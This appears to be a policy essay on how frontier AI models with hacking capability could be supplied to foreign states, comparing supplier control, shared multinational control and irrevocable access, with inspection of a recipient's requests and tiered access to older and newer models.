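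A recipient has good reasons to refuse to let foreign inspectors read its requests. The requests may reveal which weapons its army is studying or which weaknesses it has found in its own power grid, and the inspectors may work for its rivals. As a compromise, the recipient's own staff could review the warnings first, while a small team of foreign inspectors approved by both sides checks a random sample on the recipient's premises. The inspectors could report whether a breach had occurred without taking the text away. A state could still avoid monitoring by using an open model for its most sensitive work.

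If the recipient rejects even this, the supplier can offer a weaker model or limit the service to less dangerous uses. Giving a state the most capable hacking model is hard to justify when no outsider can check how the state uses it, because the other parties would learn of a breach only from its victims.

### Who should hold the switch

The best argument for irrevocable access is the record so far. A government has cut off its allies from leading models for reasons unrelated to the allies' conduct, while catastrophic misuse of open models has remained mostly a prediction. A permanent right also doesn't depend on an institution staying honest for decades. These arguments are persuasive for ordinary models but weaken as open models get better at hacking, since nobody can correct a mistake once the weights are released.

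The advantages of supplier control are speed and knowledge. The company understands its model better than any committee, has engineers on call and sees attacks on many customers at once. It can often fix a fault without cutting anyone off. But a government can override the company, as it did in June, and each unjustified cutoff drives customers towards models that nobody can switch off. Kahn reports that after the June order many more American businesses were talking about open models, and that the wish for a fallback was especially common in Europe. A supplier state that cuts off access too freely will therefore be able to stop less misuse.

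Under shared control, whoever wants to stop a service has to convince governments that have nothing to gain from stopping it. It is also the only one of these arrangements that makes a cheating recipient much more likely to lose access than an honest one, whatever the supplier wants. But the governments voting may be slow, poorly informed or open to pressure, and they can't do anything about a copy outside their control.

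Shared control therefore looks best for the most capable models. The supplier could briefly stop them in an emergency, and other members could do the same to the supplier's own machines. Irrevocable access is reasonable for models that are only slightly better than the free ones, since taking them away would prevent little misuse. Altman has been urging a version of this trade, in which governments, at least Western ones, would agree on shared standards in return for shared access.

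A recipient could hold a permanent right to an older model and a conditional right to each new one. If it broke the agreement, it would keep the older model but receive no more new ones. With open models three to nine months behind the frontier, the loss would begin to hurt within a year. Its hospitals would still have a working system, which might make the other members more willing to vote to stop the supply of new models when that was justified.
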